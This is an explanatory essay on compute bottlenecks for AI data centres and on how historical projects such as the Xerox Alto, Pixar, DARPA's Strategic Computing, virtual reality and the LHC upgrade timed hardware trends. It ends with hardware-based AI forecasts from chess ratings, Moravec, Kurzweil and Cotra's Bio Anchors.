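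By these tests, the evidence for a worldwide memory shortage in 2026 is strong. Suppliers have sold out, prices have nearly quadrupled for some products, and customers are offering to pay for factories. The evidence for a capital shortage is weak as long as lenders keep supplying tens of billions of dollars. A power shortage is harder to judge because companies rarely report how many chips they have in storage, and Microsoft's problem in 2025 may not have been typical.

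The bottleneck depends on the region. Memory suppliers sell worldwide, but spare power in Texas can't supply a data center in Virginia. In China, US export controls have cut developers off from the best American chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. One site isn't enough to show what limits the whole country, but China builds power plants quickly, so chips are a more likely bottleneck than power.

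The bottleneck also depends on how far ahead the planner is looking. A company that needs more computing next month can only rent what already exists. Over two years it can build a data center, if it can get memory and a grid connection. Over five years, manufacturers can build memory factories and utilities can connect new power plants, so logic chips and money are more likely to be the limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because expansion requires projects that take longer to complete. Developers once rented a few machines, then had to order tens of thousands of chips, and now have to wait for data centers and chip factories.

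Leading developers can postpone this limit by taking a larger share of the world's computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of it in 2025. If their computing grows fivefold a year and the world's grows 3.3-fold, they will need all of it in about three to four years, or in about two if the world's grows only 2.5-fold. After that, their computing can't grow faster than the world's.

### Ways around a constraint

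Developers will pay a lot for electricity because idle chips are so expensive. Anthropic's lenders provided about $35 billion for chips that draw a little over a gigawatt, which is almost $600 million a month over a five-year lease. In the 2024 forecast, a one-gigawatt gas plant cost about $900 million to build, or $2.5 billion with carbon capture. Even the more expensive plant would pay for itself if it let the chips start work five months earlier. Gas plants took less than two years to build in 2024, though a backlog of orders for large turbines has since made the wait longer.

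A developer can also take over an existing power connection. Three of the companies building data centers for Anthropic, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, started out mining Bitcoin, which also requires a lot of power.

Lower-precision arithmetic eases several constraints at once. Kimi K2.6's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. At 16 bits each, they would take up two terabytes, and the rack would need four times as long to read them. According to the 2024 forecast, training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would roughly double the work done per unit of power. But a model that already uses four bits per weight can gain at most another factor of four, by going down to one bit.

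Programmers can also use spare arithmetic capacity to save memory. During training, a program can discard some intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut memory use as much as fivefold with only 20% more arithmetic. During text generation, a small draft model can predict several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

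Some chip designers avoid HBM altogether. Groq's processor keeps data in memory on the chip itself and can read about 80 terabytes a second, ten times as much as one chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack. But each Groq chip holds only hundreds of megabytes, so a 500-gigabyte model would need roughly a thousand chips or more.

If no single site has enough power, a developer can split a training run across several. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way. Each site processes part of a batch, and the sites exchange results before starting the next one. Epoch AI calculated that sending signals around an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop around the United States would add about 0.11 seconds to each exchange. That leaves time for 240 million exchanges in a 300-day run, far more than a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs.

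The amount of data is a bigger problem than the distance. For a model with 16 trillion weights, a single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds per exchange, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers can install more switches and lay more fiber at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected these additions, along with faster switches, to raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ operations by 2030.

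## Which research programmes were planned around hardware trends, and how did they turn out?

Long before AI data centers, researchers planned projects that depended on hardware becoming much cheaper or faster. Five of these projects are documented well enough to compare: a personal computer at Xerox, the first computer-animated feature film, an American military program in machine intelligence, virtual reality, and the computing for an upgraded particle collider. Each had a component that didn't keep up, and that component was rarely the processor.

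### The Alto: paying early for a cheap computer

Xerox, the photocopier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 to develop technology for the electronic office of the 1980s. By April 1973, researchers there had built the first Alto, a single-user computer with a pointing device, a network connection and a screen that could display any image. Most computer users at the time shared a large machine.

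In *Personal Distributed Computing*, Butler Lampson (1988) writes that he and the Alto's other designers tried to predict how hardware would develop, and to start on a new kind of system five to ten years before anyone could sell it. As a product in 1974, the Alto would have cost $40,000 and found few buyers. By 1984, a personal computer with four times the memory and disk storage, but a screen half the size, cost about $3,500. The price had fallen 11-fold, and memory per dollar had risen about 46-fold, doubling every 22 months.

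A company could not have built a business on a $40,000 personal computer, but a laboratory needed only a few dozen machines. *Why Alto* (Lampson, 1972), a December memo, proposed making 10 to 30 Altos at about $10,500 each. That was presumably the cost of building one rather than the price a customer would have paid. The laboratory had already spent about twice as much per researcher on its shared computer. Memory accounted for a third of the Alto's cost, and a full-screen image would take up at least half of the memory. Using that much memory for an image was extravagant in 1972 but would be cheap ten years later.

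But the memo doesn't mention falling prices. It presents the Alto as an experiment that would demonstrate the laboratory's theories about cheap personal computers if they were right, and could help the researchers find out why if they were wrong. Lampson explained the five-to-ten-year rule in print only after personal computers had become common.

His colleague Alan Kay had made an explicit calculation in 1968, four years before the memo. Kay recalls in *The Early History Of Smalltalk* that he saw an early flat display, one inch square, at a conference that year and spent the rest of the meeting working out when the electronics of the desktop computer he was designing would fit on the back of such a display. Using Moore's law, he estimated the late 1970s or early 1980s. He went on to imagine a notebook computer for children, the Dynabook, and filled a cardboard model of it with lead pellets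 to work out that it should weigh less than two pounds.

Kay called the Alto an "interim Dynabook" and used it to develop software for the machine he really wanted. His group spent $230,000 on 15 Altos, or about $15,000 each, almost 50% more than Lampson had estimated.

A notebook computer close to the Dynabook arrived about ten years later than Kay's date. In 1992 he was writing on one that weighed five pounds and sold for under $700 by the end of the year. His calculation covered only the silicon of a simpler machine, but a notebook also needs a large flat screen and a battery that can run it.

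Memory was the lagging component on the Alto. Lampson calls the machine's most serious deficiency its limited memory and address space (the amount of memory a program can refer to). Few people used one graphics package because it took up too much of the machine, and a full version of the programming language Lisp proved too big. The systems that followed had 4 to 16 times as much main memory, which let their designers combine programs that had each needed a whole Alto.

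While they waited, PARC's researchers wrote software. By October 1976 the Alto had a text editor, drawing programs, electronic mail and high-quality printing. Lampson insisted that the designers use their own systems every day and engineer everything for 100 users. Kay (2004) says in *The Power Of The Context* that this made many of the most important projects usable a year or more earlier than even optimistic estimates.

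Using their own systems also led the researchers to overlook the spreadsheet, the program that later led many businesses to buy a personal computer. The laboratory had little use for spreadsheets outside its annual budget and purchase orders. People who build and use an early machine learn what they themselves will want from cheap hardware, which may differ from what most customers will want.

Xerox eventually built about 2,000 Altos. Kay said in a 2004 speech that they were 10 to 15 years ahead of comparable products. In the talk *how to invent the future part 1*, he compares the Alto to an Apple Macintosh of 1988 or 1989, which makes it 15 or 16 years ahead. By either estimate, comparable products took longer to arrive than the five to ten years Lampson's group had aimed for. In 1981 Xerox announced the Star, a product based on the Alto, but it was expensive and sold poorly. Apple did much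 more to popularize this style of computing.

### Pixar: a film that had to wait twenty years

Alvy Ray Smith, who later co-founded Pixar, also worked at PARC. He made pictures with one of the first programs for painting in color, a slow process that required a lot of editing. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alvy Ray Smith* (2010), he recalls arguments with artists whose computers drew only lines, but in real time. Smith and a colleague saw their own work as preparation, because they expected Moore's law to make color pictures just as fast.

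In *The Stuff of Dreams*, Smith (1998) gives a simple version of Moore's law, in which everything good about computers gets ten times better every five years. This is the same rate as doubling every 18 months. He tested it against the price of a full-color frame buffer, the memory that holds one picture. The first one, more than 20 years earlier, cost about $1 million in 1998 dollars. Four tenfold falls over 20 years would bring that down to $100, about the price of a graphics card in 1998.

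In the mid-1970s Smith and the computer scientist Ed Catmull were at the New York Institute of Technology, where their group decided to make the first film produced entirely by computer. Smith says in Mixergy's interview *The Story Behind Pixar* that this took 20 years and a 10,000-fold improvement in computers. He seems to have got the 10,000 by applying his own rule to 20 years, so it isn't independent evidence for the rule.

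Low End Mac's *CGI Story* reports that Catmull also made a forecast. He calculated that a 90-minute feature film would need 130,000 frames and billions of dollars' worth of computing. Moore's law implied that the same computing would cost $15 million by 1992, roughly what Disney usually spent on a film. If the account is accurate, the forecast was excellent, since Disney offered to pay for a computer-animated film in 1991. But the account is secondhand and was written long after the film's success.

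Smith recalls that in the mid-1980s, when the group worked for Lucasfilm, a Japanese company proposed a film about Monkey, the hero of a famous set of Chinese tales. The animator John Lasseter had already begun the storyboards when Smith worked out the cost. The film would have made financial sense at about $20 million, but his first estimate was $50 million, and he suspected the true figure was higher. He concluded that they were five years too early and canceled the film.

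If computing costs fall tenfold every five years, a five-year wait is right for a film where computing accounts for $33 million of the $50 million cost. The tenfold fall would bring the whole film down to about $20 million. If computing were the entire cost, the 2.5-fold gap would close in two years, but part of a film's budget pays for people, whose wages don't fall with the price of chips. A larger share for wages, or a higher true cost, would have made the wait longer.

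Smith and Catmull founded Pixar in 1986 to keep their group of about 40 people together. Lucas's divorce had cost him half his fortune, and Smith expected him to dismiss the group. Smith said in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A With Alvy Ray Smith, Cofounder of Pixar* that they already knew computers were about five years from being fast enough for a feature film. In the meantime, they planned to sell a specialized image-processing computer, since they thought only hardware could bring in enough money to pay everyone.

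The plan nearly failed. On the podcast Mindscape, Smith says that 35 venture capital firms and eight large companies turned them down, and that a deal with General Motors and Philips collapsed at the last moment. Steve Jobs, whom Apple had recently forced out, then put up $10 million, half of it to buy rights to the technology from Lucasfilm. The hardware business lost money, and Pixar ran out of cash about three times. Each time, Jobs paid the bills and took more of the employees' shares, until he owned the whole company.

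Disney made its offer in 1991, five years after the company began, and *Toy Story* opened in 1995. Smith's estimate was almost exactly right if he meant when production could start, but four years early if he meant when a film could be finished.

While they waited for faster computers, Pixar's founders worked on a method for motion blur, the smearing a camera records when something moves while the shutter is open. Without it, computer animation looks jerky. They also built a digital system for coloring Disney's hand-drawn films, which earned Disney's trust. In 1982 they made a 60-second scene for *Star Trek II*, which Smith designed around what computers could already do. Smith also turned some talented people away for the time being. When the animator Brad Bird visited Lucasfilm, Smith told him it was too soon to join because the computers were still slow and kept breaking down.

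Even in 1995 the hardware was barely adequate. Smith says each frame of *Toy Story* took seven hours on average to compute on the best workstations available. The film has roughly 115,000 frames, so a single machine would have needed about 90 years. Pixar could finish only because many machines could compute different frames at the same time.

Some obstacles had nothing to do with computer speed. Schure's institute had generous funding and more than 100 people working on traditional animation, but its own film, *Tubby the Tuba*, was so dull that Smith's group fell asleep at the premiere. Smith says the missing ingredient was Lasseter's talent for bringing characters to life. The main characters in *Toy Story* had about 700 controls each. Smith expected more realistic characters to need thousands, too many for an animator to manage, and he listed this among the problems that faster computers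 would not solve.

### Strategic Computing: a schedule for machine intelligence

DARPA launched its Strategic Computing program in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount the program's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Unlike PARC's researchers, who had deliberately avoided a grand plan, DARPA published one with dates.

The plan had several layers. Better chips would go into new parallel computers, which would run programs for vision, speech and expert reasoning. Those programs would make three military applications possible: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Each layer's milestones were timed to deliver what the layer above would need. *Timing Technology* describes the aim as advancing a set of technologies together, with Moore's law as the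 fixed trend for identifying which of them have fallen behind.

Vision for the driverless vehicle needed the largest increase in computing speed. The plan's estimates of the speed required ranged from about 10 billion to a trillion operations per second, while affordable computers in 1983 managed fewer than 100 million, a gap of 100-fold to 10,000-fold. By Smith's rule, ordinary progress would have closed the gap sometime between 1993 and 2003. DARPA wanted results sooner, so its schedule depended on beating the hardware trend, which it hoped to do with computers that had very many processors.

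In 1985 DARPA's self-driving vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at 3 kilometers an hour. Within a few years it reached about 20 kilometers an hour, but shadows and changes in the light still caused errors in its vision software. Faster computers could process more images, but the programmers didn't yet know how to write a program that recognized roads reliably. DARPA ended the project at the end of the decade.

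Some parts of the program succeeded. Speech recognition improved a great deal, and DARPA's money helped create several parallel computers, including the Connection Machine. Roland and Shiman argue that the main failure was in connecting the layers. Contractors developed the new computers and the applications at the same time, so the application teams usually had to use machines already on the market. The expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, were also hard to expand from small demonstrations to real military problems.

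The schedule made this worse because its milestones were linked. If a chip arrived two years late, it would also delay the computer that used it, the vision program that ran on the computer and the vehicle that depended on the program. PARC was less exposed to such delays because its researchers built nearly all their own hardware and software. Kay says they had a rule never to let a project depend on a system that outsiders controlled.

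Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the agency had been pursuing its goals whether or not conditions were favourable. He wanted it to act like a surfer, waiting for a wave and then using its modest budget to ride it. He judged that the wave for AI had not yet come and cut the funding. Waiting for a crossing date in this way has the usual weakness that someone must keep the field going in the meantime.

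In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford University won a DARPA race across 212 kilometers of desert. Smith's rule gives a date of 2003 for the plan's highest estimate, but the two dates are close largely by coincidence. The car's six ordinary processors could perform at most tens of billions of operations per second. It relied heavily on laser range finders and satellite navigation, which let it avoid much of the vision problem that DARPA had set out to solve.

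### Virtual reality: a gap nobody wrote down

Researchers at MIT's Media Lab in the 1980s and builders of virtual-reality headsets had a general faith that hardware would get cheaper, but *Timing Technology* mentions no estimate from either group of how much more performance they needed or what year they would have it. Others who shared their vision were no better at timing. General Magic, a company founded around 1990, planned networked pocket computers with touchscreens long before such devices sold well. One investor interviewed in 2013 had expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they did.

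Sensors, displays and batteries held back virtual reality in the 1990s, when Jaron Lanier found them too expensive. He believes that companies spent more, adjusted for inflation, on trying to build consumer products then than the roughly $2.3 billion Facebook agreed to pay for the headset company Oculus in 2014. No virtual-reality company was large enough to make small, sharp screens cheap, so this spending could not solve the problem. Mobile phone makers eventually made such screens cheap for their own reasons.

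Cheaper computing also changed headset design. To keep a virtual object still while the wearer moves, a headset has to track the position of the wearer's head. Early systems did this with magnetic, ultrasonic or optical equipment placed around the room. Newer headsets carry a camera and calculate their position from its images, which Lanier says would once have been far too expensive. A planner in 1990 who had tracked only the price of magnetic sensors would have missed this approach.

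Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, claims that someone could have built his headset by 2008. This fits with Lanier's account, which concerns the previous decade, but it is hard to test because nobody built one. Oculus began selling $300 kits to software developers in 2012, but the first consumer version cost $599 in 2016 and also needed a powerful computer. The parts available in 2008 may have been good enough for an enthusiast's prototype but not for a product. Luckey also has an obvious reason to believe that anyone who looked could have found the opportunity.

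Crossing the hardware threshold also did not create a mass market. Meta (formerly Facebook) lost more than $60 billion on its virtual- and augmented-reality division between 2021 and 2025, and most people still don't own a headset. The forecasters were right that good headsets would become affordable, but much less clearly right about how many people would want one.

### The Large Hadron Collider: a fixed date and a flat budget

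Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have made unusually explicit use of a hardware trend. CERN is upgrading its Large Hadron Collider so that up to 200 pairs of protons may collide each time two bunches cross, compared with about 60 in recent years. Software must work out which of the thousands of points in the detector belong to the same particle track. The number of possible combinations of points grows faster than the number of collisions, so computing time does too. The experiments will also record several times as many events per second.

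Around 2017 Ian Bird, who led the collider's worldwide computing grid, projected that with the software and methods of the time, the upgraded collider would need about 60 times the processing power used in 2016. Funding agencies would not increase the budget, so all the growth had to come from cheaper hardware. He expected the computing power that a fixed budget could buy to grow by about 20% a year. Over ten years that would provide about six times as much computing, so the collider would still need almost ten times more than the budget could buy.

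The answer depends heavily on the assumed yearly gain:

| Yearly gain in computing per unit of money | Growth over ten years | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.3 times | 6-fold |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 10-fold |
| 15% | 4.0 times | 15-fold |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 23-fold |

Later, the large experiments planned for gains of 10% to 20% a year, so the hardware trend had become less helpful. All of these rates are far below the 49% a year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips. The collider's programs run mostly on ordinary processors, and physicists have to rewrite them to benefit from GPUs.

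Physicists could not wait for faster computers, because the data will arrive whether or not the computers are ready, so they set out to reduce the computing power they would need. A worldwide group published a software roadmap in 2017, and in 2018 the US National Science Foundation gave $25 million to a new institute for the work. Physicists developed faster approximations for simulating particles in the detector and moved some of the reconstruction onto GPUs. The CMS experiment began using GPUs to help select events in 2022. It also created a data format that takes up only a few kilobytes per event, which many analyses can use instead of the full records.

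Storage may be the harder problem. Calculations can wait until a processor is free, but the experiments can't retake collision data that they had no room to store. Disks also have to keep the data available for years, and their price is falling more slowly than it once did.

By 2022 the projections from the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, looked much better. Their computing needs would still exceed what a flat budget could buy without further improvements in software, but would roughly fit within it if the research largely succeeded. Delays to the accelerator have also helped. In 2016 CERN expected to start the upgraded machine in 2026, but it now expects to start it in 2030. If the computing that a given budget buys grows by 15% a year, four extra years let the same budget buy 75% more.

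### How much can five cases show?

The table compares what the planners expected with what happened. Only the last two rows use a gap and a schedule that the planners published in advance.

| Program | Gap for hardware to close | Expected date | Outcome | What lagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alto | About 11-fold in price | 5 to 10 years ahead | Comparable products after 10 to 16 years | Memory |
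| Pixar | 2.5-fold or more in the cost of a film | About 1991 | Production agreed in 1991, film released in 1995 | Money, tools for animators |
| Virtual reality | Not stated | None | Consumer headset at $599 in 2016, small market | Screens, sensors, batteries |
| Strategic Computing | 100- to 10,000-fold for vision | Within about ten years | Vehicle project canceled | Vision software, links between projects |
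| Collider upgrade | About tenfold after ten years of progress | 2026, now 2030 | Not yet known | Storage, software |

Most of the evidence for the first three comes from participants looking back. Smith has given interviewers the same five-year estimate more than once, but this does not show that he wrote it down in 1986. His memory for dates is imperfect; on Mindscape he first placed Disney's offer in 1984 or 1985, then corrected himself to 1991. People describing a success also have little reason to mention their failed forecasts.

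The choice of cases is a bigger problem. *Timing Technology* points out that successes are easy to remember and look inevitable afterwards, while the failures before them are forgotten. Pixar depended on its investor, Steve Jobs, who kept funding it after any ordinary company would have closed. If he had stopped in 1989, Smith's forecast would have been just as good, but few people would have heard of it. If five teams are famous for timing a hardware trend well, we can't tell from their stories whether six teams tried or a hundred.

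The graphics laboratory at the New York Institute of Technology offers a partial comparison with Pixar. After Smith and Catmull left, the laboratory began its own computer-animated feature, *The Works*. It had similar equipment and relied on the same trend, but it started production almost at once and abandoned the film in the mid-1980s. This supports Smith's decision to cancel *Monkey*. But the two groups also had different leaders, patrons and animators, so the timing may not explain the whole difference in outcome.

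The cases are better evidence of how such plans go wrong than of how often they work. Strategic Computing shows that a detailed schedule and $1 billion can't ensure that separately developed parts fit together. The Alto shows that a sponsor can time the hardware well and still leave most of the market to others, which is one reason Branwen thinks rough forecasts are more useful to funders than to founders. Much of the important work on the Human Genome Project, and at Pixar and PARC, could be done before the hardware was cheap.

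The collider should eventually provide a fairer test. Its planners published their assumptions about budgets, hardware prices and software years ahead, and they will have to buy the computers even if their forecasts prove wrong. After 2030, anyone will be able to compare the 2017 and 2022 projections with how much computing the experiments needed and how much their budgets bought.

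## How well have hardware trends dated milestones in AI?

A hardware trend can date an AI milestone only if someone knows how much computing the milestone needs. For chess, researchers could measure how playing strength rose with computing speed, but for general intelligence they had to guess the requirement, often from estimates of how much computing the human brain does.

### Chess: a curve from speed to strength

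Chess players have ratings, which convert into expected results. On the Elo scale, a player rated $x$ points above an opponent should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

of the available points, or 76% for a lead of 200. In the 1990s the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated about 2,800, which gave computers a definite threshold.

A chess program searches through possible moves, replies and further replies. Each extra half-move of depth, called a ply, multiplies the number of positions by about 38. A method called alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to about six by skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move. These figures come from *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) by Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built the chess computer Deep Thought.

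Around 1980, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured the value of an extra ply of search by having his chess program, Belle, play 20-game matches against itself at different depths. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a difference of about 240 rating points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a difference of about 170. Overall, Thompson found a steady gain of about 200 points per ply, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. A later experiment with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond seven plies.

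If searching one ply deeper adds 200 rating points and requires six times the speed, each doubling of speed adds 77 points. With speed doubling every 18 months, a program should gain about 50 points a year. In August 1988 Deep Thought reached 750,000 positions a second, and from then on it performed at a rating of just over 2,600. It needed one more ply to match Kasparov, and ordinary hardware progress would have supplied that in about four years.

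Hsu and colleagues planned to use special chips to build a chess machine a thousand times faster. They expected it to play its first game in 1992 and wrote that the extra speed alone might make it stronger than any human. By Thompson's figure, a thousandfold speed-up adds about 770 points, which would give the machine a rating near 3,400.

Others disagreed. Regan quotes a 1990 paper by Hans Berliner and colleagues, who ran their own self-play experiments and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. An online discussion, Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, records several more forecasts, some of them from a book by the chess master David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn:

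| Forecaster | Basis | Date for a computer to beat the champion |
|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1986 | Extrapolated program ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 1994 |
| 43 experts and strong players, 1989 | Opinion | Mean 2005, median about 2000 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, in the same poll | Opinion | 1994 |
| Levy, in the same poll | Opinion | 2014 |
| Robert Hyatt, in the same poll | Opinion | 2000 |
| Hyatt, 1993 | Difficulty of judging certain pawn positions | 2010 to 2020 |

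On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, beat Kasparov by two wins to one with three draws (Washington Examiner, *Be Afraid*, 1997). The date from Levy's extrapolation was three years too early, and his personal guess, made three years later, was 17 years too late. Hyatt, who wrote the leading program Cray Blitz, had moved his own predicted date later only four years before the match, because he was thinking about what programs still did badly.

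The 1992 date failed mainly because the machine wasn't ready. In Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996), the team's manager said the project had taken longer than expected. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, added that readers had misread a graph whose projection depended on trends continuing. The project history in Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* shows that full-scale work on the new chip began only in 1992 and that the first version was released in 1995.

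The curve also overestimated Deep Blue's strength. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought. At 200 points per ply, it should have had a rating of about 3,220 and scored 5.5 out of 6 against Kasparov. It scored 3.5, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,860. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but Regan estimated a similar one, 2,850 ± 190, from the quality of the moves.

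Those results imply a gain of roughly 80 points per ply. At that rate, matching Kasparov required a machine about 75 times as fast as Deep Thought. If speed doubled every 18 months, such a machine would have arrived around the end of 1997. This is close to the actual date partly by luck, given the rating's margin of error. Correcting an error of more than a factor of two in the value of a ply made the projected date only about five years later, because Deep Thought was already close to Kasparov's rating.

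Software kept improving after the match. Later programs search the most promising moves more deeply than the rest, so an extra ply takes less than twice as much work, rather than six times as much. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a current program running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast, which implies that software alone improved by at least 48% a year.

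### Michie's poll and the missing curve

Researchers had no way to measure how general intelligence improves with faster hardware, as they could for a game by playing a program against itself at different speeds. Donald Michie reported in a 1970 essay, quoted in *Timing Technology*, that 35 of 42 researchers polled in 1969 expected a machine to approach adult human intellectual performance within ten to a hundred years. If hardware improves tenfold every five years, that range covers 18 orders of magnitude of computing power, so the poll is almost no guide to how much computing the researchers thought they needed.

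Michie added that there was fair agreement that "the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations." He based his own view on estimates suggesting that the information-handling power of computers might eventually exceed that of brains. He guessed that logic and programming would be the bottleneck, and never again speed or storage.

Gwern Branwen concludes that the hardware of the time fell short by at least six orders of magnitude. A comparison with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the neural network boom in 2012, supports him. AlexNet was trained on two gaming GPUs that cost about a thousand dollars and could together perform about 3 trillion operations a second. The CDC 7600, one of the fastest computers of 1970, cost millions of dollars and performed roughly 10 million operations a second. Per dollar, the GPUs were about nine orders of magnitude faster.

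Michie correctly identified the bottleneck in Babbage's work a century later but missed the one in his own field. He knew that computers were far from their physical limits, but he could conclude from this only that fast enough machines were possible.

### Moravec and Kurzweil: matching the brain

In a 1998 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power would match the human brain. He started with the retina, which researchers understood better than the rest of the brain. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, so Moravec scaled up his estimate to roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to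 reach that speed in the 2020s.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020, because he thought exponential growth was itself speeding up. His evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines going back to 1900, which showed price-performance doubling faster in later decades.

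Moravec's hardware date was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Kurzweil's date was too early. The best card for about $1,000 in 2019 performed about 1.3 × 10¹³, less than a thousandth of what he had predicted, although lower-precision arithmetic would close some of that gap. The acceleration he was counting on hadn't continued.

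Neither calculation was enough to predict when machines would match human intelligence, because both estimated only the computing needed to *run* a mind. An RTX 4090 still needs a program to run, and AI developers now get that program by training a neural network, which takes vastly more computing than running the network once. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, about a decade after his date for the hardware, to allow time for developing the software. That prediction is now at the early end of the range most forecasters discuss, but it didn't come from the hardware trend.

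### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report became known as Bio Anchors because she based her estimate on several biological quantities.

Most of the weight went on three versions of one idea. Suppose a neural network needs about as much computing per second as the brain, which Cotra put at around 10¹⁵ operations, with some allowance for being less efficient. The cost of training it is then

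$$\text{training computing} = F \times H \times N$$

where $F$ is the number of operations the network performs for each second of experience and $N$ is the number of examples it must learn from, which she estimated from how existing networks' need for data grows with their size. $H$, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Guessing the next word gives feedback almost at once, while running a company might give it after years. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon adds three orders of magnitude to the requirement.

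| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing done by one brain while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 10% |
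| Evolution | Computing done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. She gave each hypothesis a spread of several orders of magnitude and combined them in proportion to their weights, which produced a probability distribution over the number of operations needed with 2020 methods.

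Next she estimated how much computing developers would be able to use:

- *Price.* A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and she assumed that this would double every two and a half years.
- *Spending.* She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the output of the largest economy.
- *Algorithms.* She assumed that better methods would cut the requirement at a rate equivalent to a 30% yearly gain in computing, up to a limit.

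Multiplying the three gives the *effective* computing available in each year, measured in operations with 2020 methods. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution below that year's amount. This probability passed 50% in the early 2050s.

The method is the even-spread calculation for an unknown requirement, with a more elaborate spread.

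### Which inputs were wrong?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander compared the forecast with what had actually happened. He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had checked the forecast's inputs against data from Epoch AI. By their comparison, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while forecasters had expected 3.6-fold.

Cotra's assumptions about spending and price were close. Together they imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest that Epoch AI lists from that year, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra made these assumptions before the AI boom, and the computation used in the largest run then grew more than a thousandfold in five years.

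The bad input was algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed to be 30% a year, while Crox's figure was 200%, a threefold gain. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

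That is an improvement of about 68% a year, more than twice the rate Cotra used. She chose a lower rate because researchers had been working directly on a narrow, well-defined test. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so researchers could improve the efficiency of training one only indirectly. Progress might also have to come separately in vision, language and movement.

The estimate should have been corrected toward faster progress, though these were sensible reasons to expect slower progress. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress differed about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 researchers had made most of the easy gains at AlexNet's level of performance, but methods for the largest models still had much room to improve.

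A simplified recalculation shows how much this mattered. Alexander puts the starting point at about 10²³ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and the distance to cross at twelve orders of magnitude. With a constant growth rate, the crossing-date formula gives:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computing | Wait | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6 times | 21.6 years | 2042 |
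| Algorithms improve 68% a year, as in the AlexNet study | 4.7 times | 18.0 years | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3 times | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| Crox's figures for both algorithms and computing | 10.7 times | 11.7 years | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's 2026 growth rate for the largest language models, with threefold algorithmic progress | 15 times | 10.2 years | 2030 |

The first date is about ten years earlier than Cotra's because the simple formula leaves out the slowdown she expected in spending after 2025. The differences between the rows are more informative. Correcting only the rate for algorithms makes the date eight and a half years earlier. A tenfold error in the requirement would have moved the date by only 1.8 years, so it would take an error of more than 50,000-fold in the requirement to move it as far.

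Crox got a similar answer, 2030, by using Epoch AI's figures in a version of Tom Davidson's fuller model. Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, had extended Cotra's report in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

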